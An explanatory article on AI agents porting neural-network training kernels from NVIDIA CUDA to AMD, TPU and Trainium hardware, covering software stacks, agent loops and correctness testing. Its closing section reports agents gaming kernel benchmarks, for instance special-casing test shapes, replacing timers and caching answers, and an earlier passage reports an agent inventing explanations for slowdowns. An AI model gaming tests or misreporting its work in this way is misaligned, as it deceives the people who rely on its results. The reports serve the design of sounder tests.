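# AI-assisted porting of training code to non-NVIDIA accelerators

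## What ties a training program to one maker's chips

Training a large neural network takes many accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most training programs were developed on NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). The alternatives include AMD's GPUs, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium, and chips that companies design for their own use, such as Meta's MTIA. To use any of these, a laboratory needs a port, which is a version of its existing code that runs correctly on the new chip and fast enough to be useful. Specialists used to spend months on each port, but AI agents now do much of the work. These agents are language models that run compilers, tests and profilers in a loop until they meet a goal.

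Code for NVIDIA's GPUs is built on CUDA, the company's programming language, libraries and tools. CUDA lock-in is the difficulty of leaving NVIDIA that comes from software and skills rather than from the chips. Competing chips can have similar specifications. NVIDIA's B200 has a peak rate of 2,250 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s) in a 16-bit number format common in training, AMD's MI350X has a peak of 2,300, and both read memory at up to 8 terabytes a second. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), an account of training on AMD GPUs at Meta, gives these figures but reports that a long history of NVIDIA-specific optimisation makes it hard to carry performance over to other hardware.

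Several leading laboratories already do the work needed to train on non-NVIDIA chips. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, according to *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs (Anthropic, 2026). Meta trains recommendation models on tens of thousands of MI350X GPUs alongside its NVIDIA fleet, and has trained language models on clusters of more than 2,000. For OpenAI, *AI Chip Architectures* (Peake) lists a large commitment to AMD GPUs and the use of Cerebras chips for serving customers, but neither shows which chips train its leading models.

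### One training step, layer by layer

A training step has four parts. In the forward pass, the model turns a batch of data into predictions, and a loss function measures their error. The backward pass computes the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The chips usually work on different data, so they then exchange and sum their gradients. Finally, an optimiser uses the sums to adjust the parameters. A researcher can write all this in about a page of Python with a framework such as PyTorch, and most of what is specific to a chip lies beneath that code.

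| Layer | NVIDIA | AMD | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device name in PyTorch | cuda | cuda | tpu | neuron |
| Compiler for whole models | TorchInductor | TorchInductor | XLA | Neuron Compiler |
| Languages for hand-written kernels | CUDA, Triton | HIP, Triton | Pallas | NKI |
| Matrix multiplication | cuBLAS | hipBLASLt | code from XLA | Neuron's own operators |
| Collective communication | NCCL | RCCL | XLA, over Google's chip-to-chip links | Neuron, over NeuronLink |
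| Loading and running the code | CUDA runtime and driver | HIP runtime and ROCm driver | TPU runtime | Neuron Runtime |

When the script multiplies two matrices, it calls an operator, an operation that the framework offers and that needs an implementation for each kind of chip. PyTorch runs the implementation for whichever device holds the data. The script refers to an NVIDIA GPU as "cuda". PyTorch for ROCm, AMD's software stack, uses the same name for an AMD GPU, so existing code needs very few changes, if any, according to PyTorch's *HIP (ROCm) semantics* (2021).

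Google and Amazon register their chips as new devices, and the researcher changes the device name to "tpu" or "neuron". Both routes are new. In May 2026 PyTorch announced that Google's TorchTPU would replace an older bridge once TorchTPU became public, and Amazon's TorchNeuron is in public beta. Amazon's *What is TorchNeuron?* says that when PyTorch is executing operations one at a time, any operation without a Trainium version runs on the host computer's ordinary processor, with a warning. If PyTorch is compiling the model, an operation that the Neuron software cannot translate makes the compilation fail by default.

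Compiling a model means capturing its operations as a graph, so that a compiler can fuse neighbouring operations into one kernel, a small program that runs on the accelerator. Fusing reduces how often data moves to and from memory. For both makers' GPUs, PyTorch's own compiler, TorchInductor, writes kernels in Triton, a Python-based language that can be compiled for several makers' chips. Google and Amazon bypass TorchInductor by translating the graph into StableHLO, a shared notation for operations on arrays of numbers, and passing it to their own compilers. Google's compiler is XLA, which also compiles programs written in JAX, Google's framework. Changes in text length or batch size can force a fresh compilation, a problem that Basile and colleagues were still working on in April 2026.

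The forward and backward passes spend much of their time on matrix multiplication, which depends on libraries that NVIDIA has tuned for years. AMD has counterparts to the main ones, though Zhang and colleagues still rate its matrix library as less mature than cuBLAS on irregular shapes. If no library has an operation, someone has to write a kernel for it by hand. Triton source can run on both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. CUDA source must be translated into HIP, AMD's CUDA-like language, to run on AMD GPUs. A TPU needs a kernel written in Pallas, and Trainium needs one in NKI, the Neuron Kernel Interface. Training also requires a backward version of each custom operation.

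The gradient exchange is a form of collective communication, in which many chips combine or share data. PyTorch again keeps NVIDIA's name, so a script on AMD hardware specifies "nccl" but runs AMD's library, RCCL. At Meta, RCCL at first ran at half the speed of NCCL, and Zhang and colleagues brought it to within 10–15% of NCCL's speed. One problem was that an RCCL protocol wrote data in 128-byte pieces, while AMD's GPUs have 64-byte cache lines, so every write was split in two. Nothing in the researcher's Python would have revealed this. Among other repairs, they added a protocol that fits 56 bytes of data and 8 bytes of flags into one cache line, which doubled the speed of two common exchanges.

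TPUs and Trainium also differ from GPUs in their communication hardware. According to *How to Think About TPUs*, each TPU links directly to four or six neighbours in a grid whose edges wrap around, whereas GPUs in the same group can reach one another in a single hop. AWS says Trainium2 has 20 cores set aside for collective communication.

Even the optimiser can tie a program to one maker's chips. Meta uses one called Shampoo, which periodically computes the fourth roots of large matrices. On NVIDIA GPUs, the cuSOLVER library handles the hard part, eigendecomposition. Meta and AMD engineers had to rework AMD's equivalent, rocSOLVER, before training with Shampoo became competitive on the MI350X.

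At the lowest level of the software, the driver and runtime load compiled code onto the chip and start it. Nothing at this level carries over to another maker's chips. A compiled CUDA program consists of instructions for NVIDIA chips, and AMD's GPUs have different instruction sets (AMD, 2026, *From CUDA to AMD ROCm Software Without Starting Over*).

### Many threads or one large matrix unit

For a programmer, the most important hardware difference is between GPUs of either make and TPUs or Trainium. A GPU runs many small threads. In NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, launching a kernel starts many threads that all execute the kernel's code in parallel. The hardware runs these threads in groups and switches to another group when one has to wait for memory. Caches keep recently used data close by without instructions from the program. NVIDIA's H100 has 528 units that can each work on a separate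 group, compared with 8 similar units in Google's TPU v5p, by the count in *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026). Having many units makes a GPU more flexible but also makes its peak speed harder to reach.

A TPU does most of its arithmetic in a few large matrix units, each a grid of multipliers that measures 128 by 128 on most generations and 256 by 256 on the TPU v6e. The weights stay in the grid while the data flows through, and each cell adds its product to a running sum and passes the sum on. To keep the grid busy, software copies blocks of data from the chip's main memory into a small, fast on-chip memory, and fetches the next block while the grid works on the current one. A programmer writing in Pallas sees a single thread, according to JAX's *TPU Pipelining*, and the compiler coordinates the chip's units.

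Trainium uses the same design. AWS's *The Trainium Memory Hierarchy* states that its cores have no hardware cache, so the programmer or the compiler must specify every movement of data. The main on-chip memory has about 20 times the bandwidth of the memory outside the core, but in Trainium3 it holds only 32 mebibytes per core, according to AWS's specifications. A second memory, of 2 mebibytes, collects the results of matrix multiplications. If a kernel's working data is too large for either memory, the compiler adds transfers to the next memory down, which slow the kernel.

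This is why a CUDA kernel can often be translated to run on an AMD GPU but needs rewriting for a TPU or Trainium. Much of a CUDA kernel's code specifies which thread handles which element and how the threads share results. Those decisions matter little in a TPU kernel, where the author has to decide which blocks of data to move and when.

The difference also affects model design. Basile and colleagues often see models with attention heads of dimension 64, while current TPUs work best at 128 or 256. A dimension of 64 fills at most half the width of a 128-wide grid. The remedy is to change the model, which also changes the researcher's experiment somewhat.

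### Why running is not enough

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a program turns into useful work. For language models the usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation (a FLOP is one floating-point operation), which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines in this form:

$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOPs per token}}{\text{peak FLOPs per second}}$$

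The numerator counts only the arithmetic the model requires, so computing the same thing twice doesn't raise utilisation. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives figures for a model with 7.5 billion parameters outside its embedding table. Each of these parameters requires about six operations per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, for a total of 45.0 billion. Attention over a sequence of 8,192 tokens adds 12.9 billion, bringing the total to 57.9 billion operations per token. If a GPU with a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s processes 15,000 tokens a second, it does about 869 TFLOP/s of useful work, and its utilisation is 35%.

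Real training runs stay far below 100%. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100 GPUs. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on NVIDIA's B300, and 18% after counting the slow periods that follow restarts. The fair comparison for a port is therefore the same model's percentage on its original chip. If the original runs at 40% and the port at 4%, the laboratory needs ten of the new chips to replace one of the old, assuming equal peaks. Few laboratories would have a use for such a port, even if its results were correct.

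This measure differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display, which can stay high while the chip mostly waits for memory. Methods for calculating it also differ between chips. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) computes the ratio for both GPUs and TPUs, but its TPU figure divides by only the time the chip spent executing the counted operations. This excludes idle time and makes the figure higher.

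A single slow kernel can make a ported training program much slower. In *HipKittens*, Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues (2025) tested the backward pass of a common form of attention on AMD's MI355X. The version in AMD's own kernel library ran at 30% of the best available speed, and PyTorch's ran at 24%. If that operation takes a fifth of a training step at full speed, running it at 24% lengthens the step by more than 60%. AMD's software has improved since those measurements in November 2025, but the same arithmetic applies to any chip whose library lacks a fast kernel for an operation the program uses.

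Engineers can tune such kernels one at a time when a company is about to serve a finished model to millions of people. But Zhang and colleagues note that a company runs orders of magnitude more training trials during research than it produces finished models, so nobody can tune the kernels for each trial by hand, and the software has to be fast from the start.

### Porting before agents

HIP follows CUDA so closely that much of a port to AMD is renaming. In an example from a migration guide by AMD (2026), cudaMalloc becomes hipMalloc and cublasSgemm becomes hipblasSgemm. AMD's HIPIFY tools automate this. hipify-clang parses the program as a compiler would, while hipify-perl matches patterns in the text, which is quicker but leaves more to check. In an internal test by AMD, HIPIFY preserved up to 81% of the source code of a 659-line signal-processing program. That figure does not measure speed,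 and the program is much smaller than a training stack.

HIPIFY leaves some code for people to convert by hand. It misses the fragments of NVIDIA assembly language that are common in CUDA code. It also does not fully support kernels that a program compiles while running, so the developers of the physics code Octopus converted theirs by hand, according to *Extending the reach of real-space real-time TDDFT* (2026). Differences in the size of thread groups can cause errors that are harder to notice. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and AMD's data-centre GPUs run them in groups of 64. Some CUDA code collects a yes-or-no result from every thread in a group and stores the results as 32 bits. With a group of 64, half the results are lost, and the program may keep running with wrong numbers.

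Translation does not have to leave two codebases to maintain. *Mixed-Precision Performance Portability of FFT-Based GPU-Accelerated Algorithms for Block-Triangular Toeplitz Matrices* (2025) describes keeping only the CUDA source and running HIPIFY on it at every build. This suits code that translates cleanly, but any AMD-specific fix has to go in the CUDA source or the build system.

Spectral Compute tried to avoid translation altogether with SCALE, a compiler that accepts CUDA source, including the assembly fragments, and produces code for AMD GPUs. It can pack two 32-thread groups into one group of 64, or use the full 64 and warn about suspicious lines. In *Ahead-Of-Time Compilation of CUDA for HPC platforms*, Kitching and van Dongen of Spectral Compute report that SCALE covers 90% of the functions in CUDA's runtime interface, 70% of those in the driver interface and all of cuBLAS. Their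 tests are mostly scientific and general-purpose programs. Their coverage list includes no library for collective communication, which large training runs need, and they list optimised handling of NVIDIA's matrix instructions as future work. ZLUDA, a related project described in *CASS* (2025), translates compiled CUDA programs as they run. Kitching and van Dongen say it does not support AMD's data-centre GPUs.

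For a researcher who writes plain PyTorch, the framework itself is the best porting tool. AMD claims that most migrations to its GPUs need no code changes, which is plausible if the goal is only to get a program to start. Making it run fast can take more work, even in Triton, where the same source compiles for both makers' GPUs. A Triton kernel has settings, such as how many blocks of data to fetch ahead, that someone has to retune for the new chip. Zhang and colleagues find that recent NVIDIA GPUs do well with four to seven of these prefetch stages, while AMD's MI350X does well with about two because it lacks NVIDIA's hardware for copying data in the background.

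HipKittens, by Hu and colleagues, is a library for writing fast kernels on AMD GPUs. Programmers write kernels as operations on tiles, which are small rectangular blocks of a matrix. Hu and colleagues had built a similar library for NVIDIA GPUs, and they found that the tile operations carried over almost unchanged, but the layout of tiles in memory and the order of loading and computing had to change. One scheduling method, which gives different groups of threads different jobs, underperformed on AMD's chips. Their forward attention kernel for AMD takes about 500 lines and on average outperformed AMD's own, which experts had written in assembly language.

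Such a library shortens each kernel, but someone still has to write the kernels and learn the chip well enough to build the layer beneath them. For AMD's GPUs, that included working out how to stop threads from clashing when they read the same memory bank, because AMD's instruction manual did not fully document this behaviour.

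## How an agent ports a kernel, step by step

An agent ports a kernel by trial and error. It writes a version for the new chip, runs it there, reads the error messages and timings, and tries again. In outline, the loop looks like this:

```
kernel    = a kernel that takes up enough of the workload's time
reference = the original code's outputs on fixed test inputs
code      = translate(kernel, notes on the new chip)

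repeat until code compiles and matches reference, or attempts run out:
    code = repair(code, error message or wrong values)

best = code
repeat until time runs out or several changes in a row fail:
    trial = apply(propose(best, profile(best)), best)
    if trial compiles, matches reference and is faster than best:
        best = trial
    else:
        discard trial and record why it failed
```

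Gimlet Labs' KForge can generate kernels for NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Apple chips in six languages, according to *KForge* (Sereda, Bartan and colleagues, 2026). AMD's *GEAK V3* describes an agent for AMD's own GPUs. KForge covers the whole porting loop, while GEAK V3 mainly covers the second half, because it usually starts from a kernel that already runs on AMD hardware. In both systems, ordinary code runs the loop and calls a language model for the steps that need judgment.

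| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a kernel | Profile of the real workload | One kernel to port | The kernel takes too little time to matter |
| Fix the reference | Original code, realistic inputs | Expected outputs, tolerance, starting speed | The tests miss shapes that training uses |
| Translate | Original code, an example, notes on the chip | A first version | Assumptions about the old chip survive |
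| Compile | The new version | A program or error messages | The code calls functions that the new chip lacks |
| Repair | The code and its errors | A corrected version | One repair causes another error |
| Test | The program and the test inputs | A pass, or a list of differences | The program runs but gives wrong values |
| Profile | A correct kernel | Timings and hardware counts | Useful signals get lost among hundreds of numbers |
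| Propose a change | The kernel and its profile | One edit to try | The reasoning sounds right but is false |
| Keep or discard | Old and new results | The best version so far | A faster kernel doesn't speed up the whole program |

### Choosing a kernel and fixing its test

If the new chip lacks an operator, the agent has to supply it. Otherwise the agent starts from a profile, which records how long each kernel takes in the real workload. In AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026), the successor to GEAK V3 ranks kernels by multiplying each one's share of GPU time by the speedup that seems achievable. The share matters because making a kernel that takes 2% of the time five times as fast saves only 1.6% of the total, while making one that takes 60% just 1.15 times as fast saves almost 8%.

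Some kernels have no available source code to translate. Sereda and colleagues profiled OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model on an NVIDIA B200 and found that several of the ten most time-consuming kernels, including some for attention, are distributed only in compiled form. They excluded these and worked on three kernels with published source. A lab moving off NVIDIA hardware also needs the compiled-only kernels, so its agent has to write them from a plain PyTorch version of the same computation.

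Next the agent needs a fixed reference, made up of test inputs, the original code's outputs, and the largest difference from those outputs that still counts as a match. GEAK V3 looks for existing tests in the codebase and writes its own if it finds none. It then locks the correctness test and the benchmark for all later attempts, and records the starting speed. An agent that could change the tests might pass by weakening them.

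The right tolerance depends on the program. *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) by default lets HIP kernels differ from PyTorch by about one part in ten thousand. *Performance Profiling on AMD GPUs* (Sitaraman, 2026) required agreement to one part in a trillion for a double-precision scientific kernel. Training kernels also need a reference for the backward pass. The first version of *KForge* (Sereda, St. John and colleagues, 2025) generated only forward passes and left backward passes to future work.

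### Translating and repairing

For ports to AMD, HIPIFY can do the renaming before the model starts. Developers can also mix HIP and CUDA in one program and still compile it as CUDA, according to AMD's *HIP porting guide*, so an agent can convert a few files at a time and test each conversion on the original NVIDIA hardware. If the code works there but fails on an AMD GPU, the likely cause is a difference between the chips rather than a renaming error.

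KForge has the model write the new kernel directly. The prompt contains a task description, the PyTorch code to replace, and a small example in the target language. In the 2025 version, the example added two vectors.

The prompt can also include a working kernel for another chip, which raises some models' success rates and lowers others'. Sereda and colleagues tested this with Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs, giving each model one attempt per task. On the hardest tasks, adding a CUDA version raised Claude Opus 4's success rate from 22% to 42% and GPT-5's from 44% to 48%, but lowered o3's from 44% to 28%. A CUDA kernel shows how to divide up the work, but it also contains choices that suit only NVIDIA's chips. Liu and colleagues warn that HIPIFY's output can likewise keep block sizes, memory layouts and thread-group sizes that suit only NVIDIA's chips.

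If an attempt fails, KForge adds the result to the next prompt and requests a repair. It distinguishes replies with no usable code, compilation errors, crashes, and outputs with the wrong shape or values. Compilation errors are usually easier to repair because the message points to a line. Wrong values are common and give the model much less information about the fault. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 one attempt at each of 200 HIP kernels. About 76% compiled but only 24% were correct, so roughly two-thirds of the kernels that compiled gave wrong answers or failed when run.

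More rounds do not always solve the problem. In the 2025 KForge tests, most of the success came on the first attempt, and later rounds brought smaller gains. Sereda and colleagues suspect that a model gets stuck with a poor overall approach when it keeps editing its previous answer.

### A sum that loses half its inputs

Thread groups are a typical source of wrong values. Suppose 64 threads each hold one number, `x`, and the program needs the total. Threads in the same group can read one another's values directly, so programs often add them up in rounds. In HIP, a sum that still assumes NVIDIA's groups of 32 might look like this:

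```
int lane = threadIdx.x % warpSize;      // position within the group
for (int offset = 16; offset > 0; offset /= 2)
    x += __shfl_down(x, offset);        // add the value 'offset' places along
if (lane == 0) atomicAdd(total, x);     // first thread adds the group's sum
```

The built-in variable `warpSize` holds the chip's group size. AMD's *Kernel Language Syntax* gives it as 32 on NVIDIA's GPUs and 64 on the AMD family that includes the MI355X.

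Suppose every `x` is 1. On an NVIDIA GPU, the 64 threads form two groups of 32. The five rounds use offsets of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the value in each group's first thread doubles every round, from 1 to 32. Each group then adds 32 to the total, which comes to 64.

On the MI355X, the 64 threads form a single group. The same five rounds leave the first thread with 32, which is the sum of the numbers from threads 0 to 31. No other thread has position 0, so nothing adds the remaining 32 numbers. The program returns 32 and reports no error.

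The fix is to start from half the actual group size:

```
for (int offset = warpSize / 2; offset > 0; offset /= 2)
```

The offset now starts at 32 on the MI355X, and the extra round brings the sum to 64. On NVIDIA it still starts at 16, so the same source works on both.

The error comes from mixing a fixed number with `warpSize`. If the code had also used 32 to work out each thread's position, threads 0 and 32 would each have added 32, and the total would have been right. Daily's *warpSize likely incorrect for AMD GPU* reports a similar mixture in MAGMA, a linear algebra library. llama.cpp, a program for running language models, adopted the same remedy in IMbackK's *Start work on wave 64 optimizeation* (2025). One commit in that change, *HIP: Prepare reduction operators for wave 64*, replaces a fixed starting offset of 16 with half the group's width.

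An agent could also pass the test on the MI355X by changing 16 to 32, but the program would then fail on AMD's next chip, the MI455X. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that the MI455X goes back to groups of 32 threads. A thread that tries to read past the end of its group gets its own value back, so the unnecessary round would double each group's sum and the program would return 128.

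A kernel that runs correctly on AMD's MI355X still needs further work for the newer MI455X. Shan and colleagues say the two chips have completely different instruction sets, so separate kernels must be written and tested. In July 2026, PyTorch's early support for the MI455X still lacked kernels designed for groups of 32 threads. Even a laboratory that stays with AMD therefore has to repeat much of a port for a new generation, though it can reuse the reference and the tests.

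### From correct to fast

Once a kernel is correct, KForge's performance-analysis agent reads the profile and recommends one change, which goes into the generation agent's next prompt. Sereda and colleagues separate the two jobs because profiles are long and contain few useful signals, and models find relevant facts less reliably in long inputs. The separation also lets a user choose a different model for each job.

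The performance-analysis agent can read images as well as text. NVIDIA's profiler exports tables, but Apple offers no programming interface for its GPU profiles, so a script clicks through Apple's Xcode software and takes screenshots. On the hardest Metal tasks in the 2025 tests, the agent's advice raised the share of GPT-5's kernels that were correct and faster than PyTorch from 34% to 44%, but it did not raise the share that were at least 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

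Sitaraman's account of work on an AMD MI250 shows the keep-or-discard stage in more detail. The kernel was already in HIP, so the work was tuning, not translation. Claude Opus 4.7, working in the Cursor code editor, had instructions to try one change after another, record the reason for each result, and stop after five failures. Sitaraman later raised the limit to ten. About 45 experiments over four working days cut the running time from 46.7 seconds to 1.65. Sitaraman estimates that the same work would have taken weeks or months by hand.

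The most successful changes made better use of the thread groups. In one calculation, a single thread added numbers while the other 63 in its group waited. The agent replaced this with a sum across all 64 threads, much like the one in the example above, and the running time fell from 26.5 seconds to 13.2.

Many other changes failed, sometimes for reasons hard to predict. Removing an old print statement freed some of the chip's registers, which normally helps, but made the kernel 4.4% slower. The agent also gave some false explanations, more than once blaming a slowdown in its log on an instruction that does not exist on that chip. The timing and correctness tests still made the right decision possible, but a false explanation can misdirect later experiments. Sitaraman recommends that the agent support each explanation with measurements or the compiled code.

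The agent was also poor at judging when to stop. The limit on failures never ended a phase of the project, and Sitaraman had to call off the last series of experiments while the agent was preparing another.

A change that passes these tests may still barely speed up the whole program. Sereda and colleagues' three kernels ranged from 1% slower to 13% faster than NVIDIA's at the batch size used for their full test on the B200. Together they raised the model's output by 2.1%. GEAK v4 therefore measures the complete workload before accepting a kernel. It also has a separate agent apply each change to a clean copy of the code and repeat the measurement, so it does not rely on results from the agent that wrote the change.

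### GEAK V3 and whole codebases

The original *GEAK* (2025) wrote Triton kernels from short descriptions. GEAK V3 works on existing codebases, with kernels in Triton, HIP and FlyDSL, another language for AMD kernels. This is closer to a laboratory's problem, because other files in a training program usually control when a kernel runs, prepare its inputs and compile it. Changing the kernel may require changing all of them.

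GEAK V3 first finds the files connected to the kernel, fixes the tests and records a profile. It then plans several approaches, such as changing how the kernel reads memory, adjusting how many threads it starts, or restructuring the algorithm. It gives each approach to a separate agent with its own copy of the codebase. The agents produce patches (lists of edits that can cover several files), and GEAK V3 tests every patch the same way. The next round starts from the best patch that passes.

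In one of AMD's examples, a kernel for laser-scanner data used a single thread to check every point and find those inside a box. GEAK V3 divided the points among many threads. This and two smaller changes made the kernel about 14 times as fast. Because the threads now compete for places in the output list, the order of the points can vary between runs, and a test has to allow for that.

During a session, the system records profiles, strategies, and both successful and failed patches so that agents don't repeat one another's mistakes. It also carries lessons about particular codebases from one session to the next. Sitaraman's log was a simpler record with the same purpose.

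As they work, agents retrieve passages from a knowledge base of documents on GPU optimisation. Users can add their own documents. GEAK V3 can also compare old and improved versions of a kernel and store what improved it.

An agent can speed up some slow operations without writing a new kernel. For matrix multiplication, GEAK V3 records the exact matrix sizes a program uses, runs AMD's tuning tool on each size, and has the program use the fastest existing kernel for each. This avoids most of the risk of writing new code.

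### What ROCm.AI and Hyperloom add

AMD introduced ROCm.AI, a set of tools, in July 2026. StorageReview reports that the tools became generally available with ROCm 10. They include a command-line program for installing and running AI software, a collection of instructions called AMD Skills, and Hyperloom, a system that optimises whole workloads.

AMD Skills work inside coding assistants such as Claude, Cursor and Codex. According to AMD, they give the assistant the company's own guidance on installing, migrating, debugging and optimising software. For a laboratory porting a training program, they are the more useful part of ROCm.AI because they directly support the translation and repair steps.

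AMD's *Hyperloom* describes a system that runs kernel tuning as part of a larger loop. One component runs the workload and records traces, and another finds the bottlenecks and ranks possible improvements. GEAK and a search system called Arbor then look for faster kernels and settings in parallel. Hyperloom checks each candidate for correctness and measures its effect on the whole workload. When the time limit expires, it produces a report.

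AMD says this reduces weeks of work to hours. However, Hyperloom is built for inference, which means running a trained model. It supports two inference frameworks, vLLM and SGLang, and its first release covers the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X. A lab that wants a similar loop for training has to build its own way to measure a complete training step.

### Why models write CUDA better than other kernel languages

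Language models learn to write kernels largely from existing code, and most of that code is for NVIDIA's GPUs. The datasets listed in the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) mainly contain CUDA and Triton. *ConCuR* (Kong, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that good examples are scarce even in CUDA, because companies keep most of their best kernels private.

HIP is easier for a model trained on CUDA code, because the two share most of their syntax. Pallas and NKI are probably harder, because kernels for TPUs and Trainium have much less in common with CUDA.

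It is hard to say how much of the difference in results comes from the training data. GPT-5 solved more than 90% of the CUDA tasks in KForge (Sereda et al., 2025) but 24% of the HIP tasks set by Liu and colleagues. However, KForge allowed five rounds and the HIP test only one. GPT-5 also solved 65–78% of the easier Metal tasks on its first attempt, without a CUDA version to copy. Metal code is scarce, as HIP code is, so differences in the prompts and tests probably explain part of the low HIP score.

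One remedy is to put the missing knowledge in the prompt, as KForge's examples, GEAK V3's knowledge base and AMD Skills do. This is cheap and works with any model, but someone must already have written the knowledge down. An agent relying on AMD's manual, for example, would lack the memory details that HipKittens had to work out.

Search lets an agent make up for weak knowledge with more attempts. When Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 184 Triton kernels on the MI355X, it had solved 8% after one round of feedback and 30% after three. But every attempt needs a chip to run on. Shan and colleagues report a shortage of GPUs for software development inside AMD, which agents have made worse because one engineer can run dozens of agents at once. In a laboratory, these attempts would use some of the computing time that the port is meant to provide.

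The third remedy is further training. Liu and colleagues, who work at AMD, built a collection of 62,153 HIP kernels, many of them written by GPT-5, and kept only those that ran correctly on AMD's GPUs. They used this collection to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Learning from the examples raised its success rate on the 200 HIP tasks from 14.5% to 31.5%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded kernels for compiling, giving correct results and running fast, then raised it to 34%.

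The trained model did better than GPT-5, a much larger general model from August 2025. This suggests that kernels written by a model and checked on the real chip can partly replace the missing human examples. The test tasks were not in the training data, but Liu and colleagues could not rule out that it contained close variants of them. In the Triton tests, every model, including the trained one, failed on all the kernels at the highest difficulty level.

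## How a port is checked, and how errors get through

The porting loop keeps a new kernel only if its outputs match the original's. The outputs of two correct kernels are rarely identical, so every test has to allow some difference, and a real error can pass if it changes the outputs by less than that.

### Why correct kernels disagree

Chips store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 again and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then the exact total, 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Two programs that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore give different totals without either having a bug.

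Kernels split large sums among threads, and the best way to split them differs between chips, so a port usually changes the order of addition. It may also change the number format. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, while bf16, a 16-bit format common in training, holds between two and three. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can also multiply 32-bit matrices in a shortened format called TF32, which a PyTorch setting turns on, so two runs that both use 32-bit numbers can multiply them at different precision.

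A typical test accepts an output if

$$|\text{output} - \text{reference}| \le a + r \times |\text{reference}|$$

Here *a* is a fixed allowance and *r* is an allowance proportional to the reference value. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets both by estimating the rounding error. In a 32-bit sum of *N* numbers, the error is roughly 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ times the square root of *N*. It grows this slowly because upward and downward roundings partly cancel. For a million numbers, it is about 0.00012. Several sums in a row, with exponentials in between, can bring it to 0.0006, so the paper uses 0.001 for both allowances. For bf16, it uses 0.01.

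A stricter numerical tolerance rejects good kernels. KernelBench, a set of 250 CUDA tasks, originally used a tolerance of 0.0001. In a later study that built on KernelBench, applying that tolerance reduced the share of single-operator tasks that GPT-5.5 solved from 99% to 83%, mostly because kernels with large sums no longer passed.

A test with loose tolerances can accept a faulty kernel. Suppose a kernel averages 100 values, all close to 1, but its loop stops one value too early, so it returns about 0.99. If the absolute and relative tolerances are both 0.01, the test accepts anything from 0.98 to 1.02, and the kernel passes. If they were both 0.001, it would fail. Instead of guessing at a tolerance, a tester can compute the answer in 64-bit arithmetic and measure how far the original kernel and the port each are from it. If both use the same number format and the port's error is many times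 the original's, rounding is unlikely to be the cause.

Sometimes even a strict tolerance doesn't help. One KernelBench task asks for the average of max(0, 1 − *pt*) over a table of predictions *p*, where each column has a target *t* of 1 or −1. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that used the targets by row instead of by column. Take a table with 0.9 and 0.1 in the first row, 0.2 and 0.6 in the second, and targets of 1 and −1:

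| | Four terms | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, targets by column | 0.1, 1.1, 0.8, 1.6 | 0.90 |
| Faulty, targets by row | 0.1, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6 | 0.95 |

The benchmark's table of random predictions had 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns. At that size the differences almost cancel, leaving a typical gap of about 0.00001, which would pass even KernelBench's original test. A less random input exposes the error. If every prediction is 1 in columns with a target of 1 and 0 elsewhere, and half the targets are 1, the correct answer is 0.5 but the faulty kernel returns 1.

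### How agents game the tests

An agent asked to write a fast kernel that passes a test sometimes finds a way to pass without doing the required computation. In one KernelBench task, the kernel has to replace negative numbers with zero. The test inputs all lay between 0 and 1, so there was nothing to replace. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the test's shape and, if so, returned it unchanged. The kernel passed, with a reported speedup of 374 times.

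Zhang, Yu and colleagues responded with hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative inputs exposed most of the shortcuts. The tests also exposed unintentional errors, such as a kernel that computed a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. Its result was off by less than 0.0001 on the standard inputs but by as much as 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

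Such tests work only while they stay hidden from the agent. If an agent learns which inputs failed, it can adjust its kernel to those inputs without fixing the underlying fault. But a porting agent needs to see wrong values to correct them, so a laboratory should keep a second set of inputs for the final check and give the agent no feedback on it.

Agents also interfere with speed measurements. NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions from agents, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, in 6.4% of submissions, was to compute in a less precise format and convert the answer back, which passes the correctness test if the tolerance is loose enough. Another 3.3% replaced the timing functions. In 2.5%, the kernel moved work to a queue that the timer did not cover, and in 1.6% it stored the answers during the correctness test and returned them during the timed runs.

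Calling an existing library is harder to judge. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes programs that call the original PyTorch operator and pass its result through a custom kernel that only copies it. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write CUDA kernels, reports that a small model that cannot write a correct kernel earns rewards only for programs like these, so it learns to produce more of them. But for a laboratory porting its code, a call to a well-tuned library may be the best solution, and it misleads only people who believe the agent has written a new kernel.

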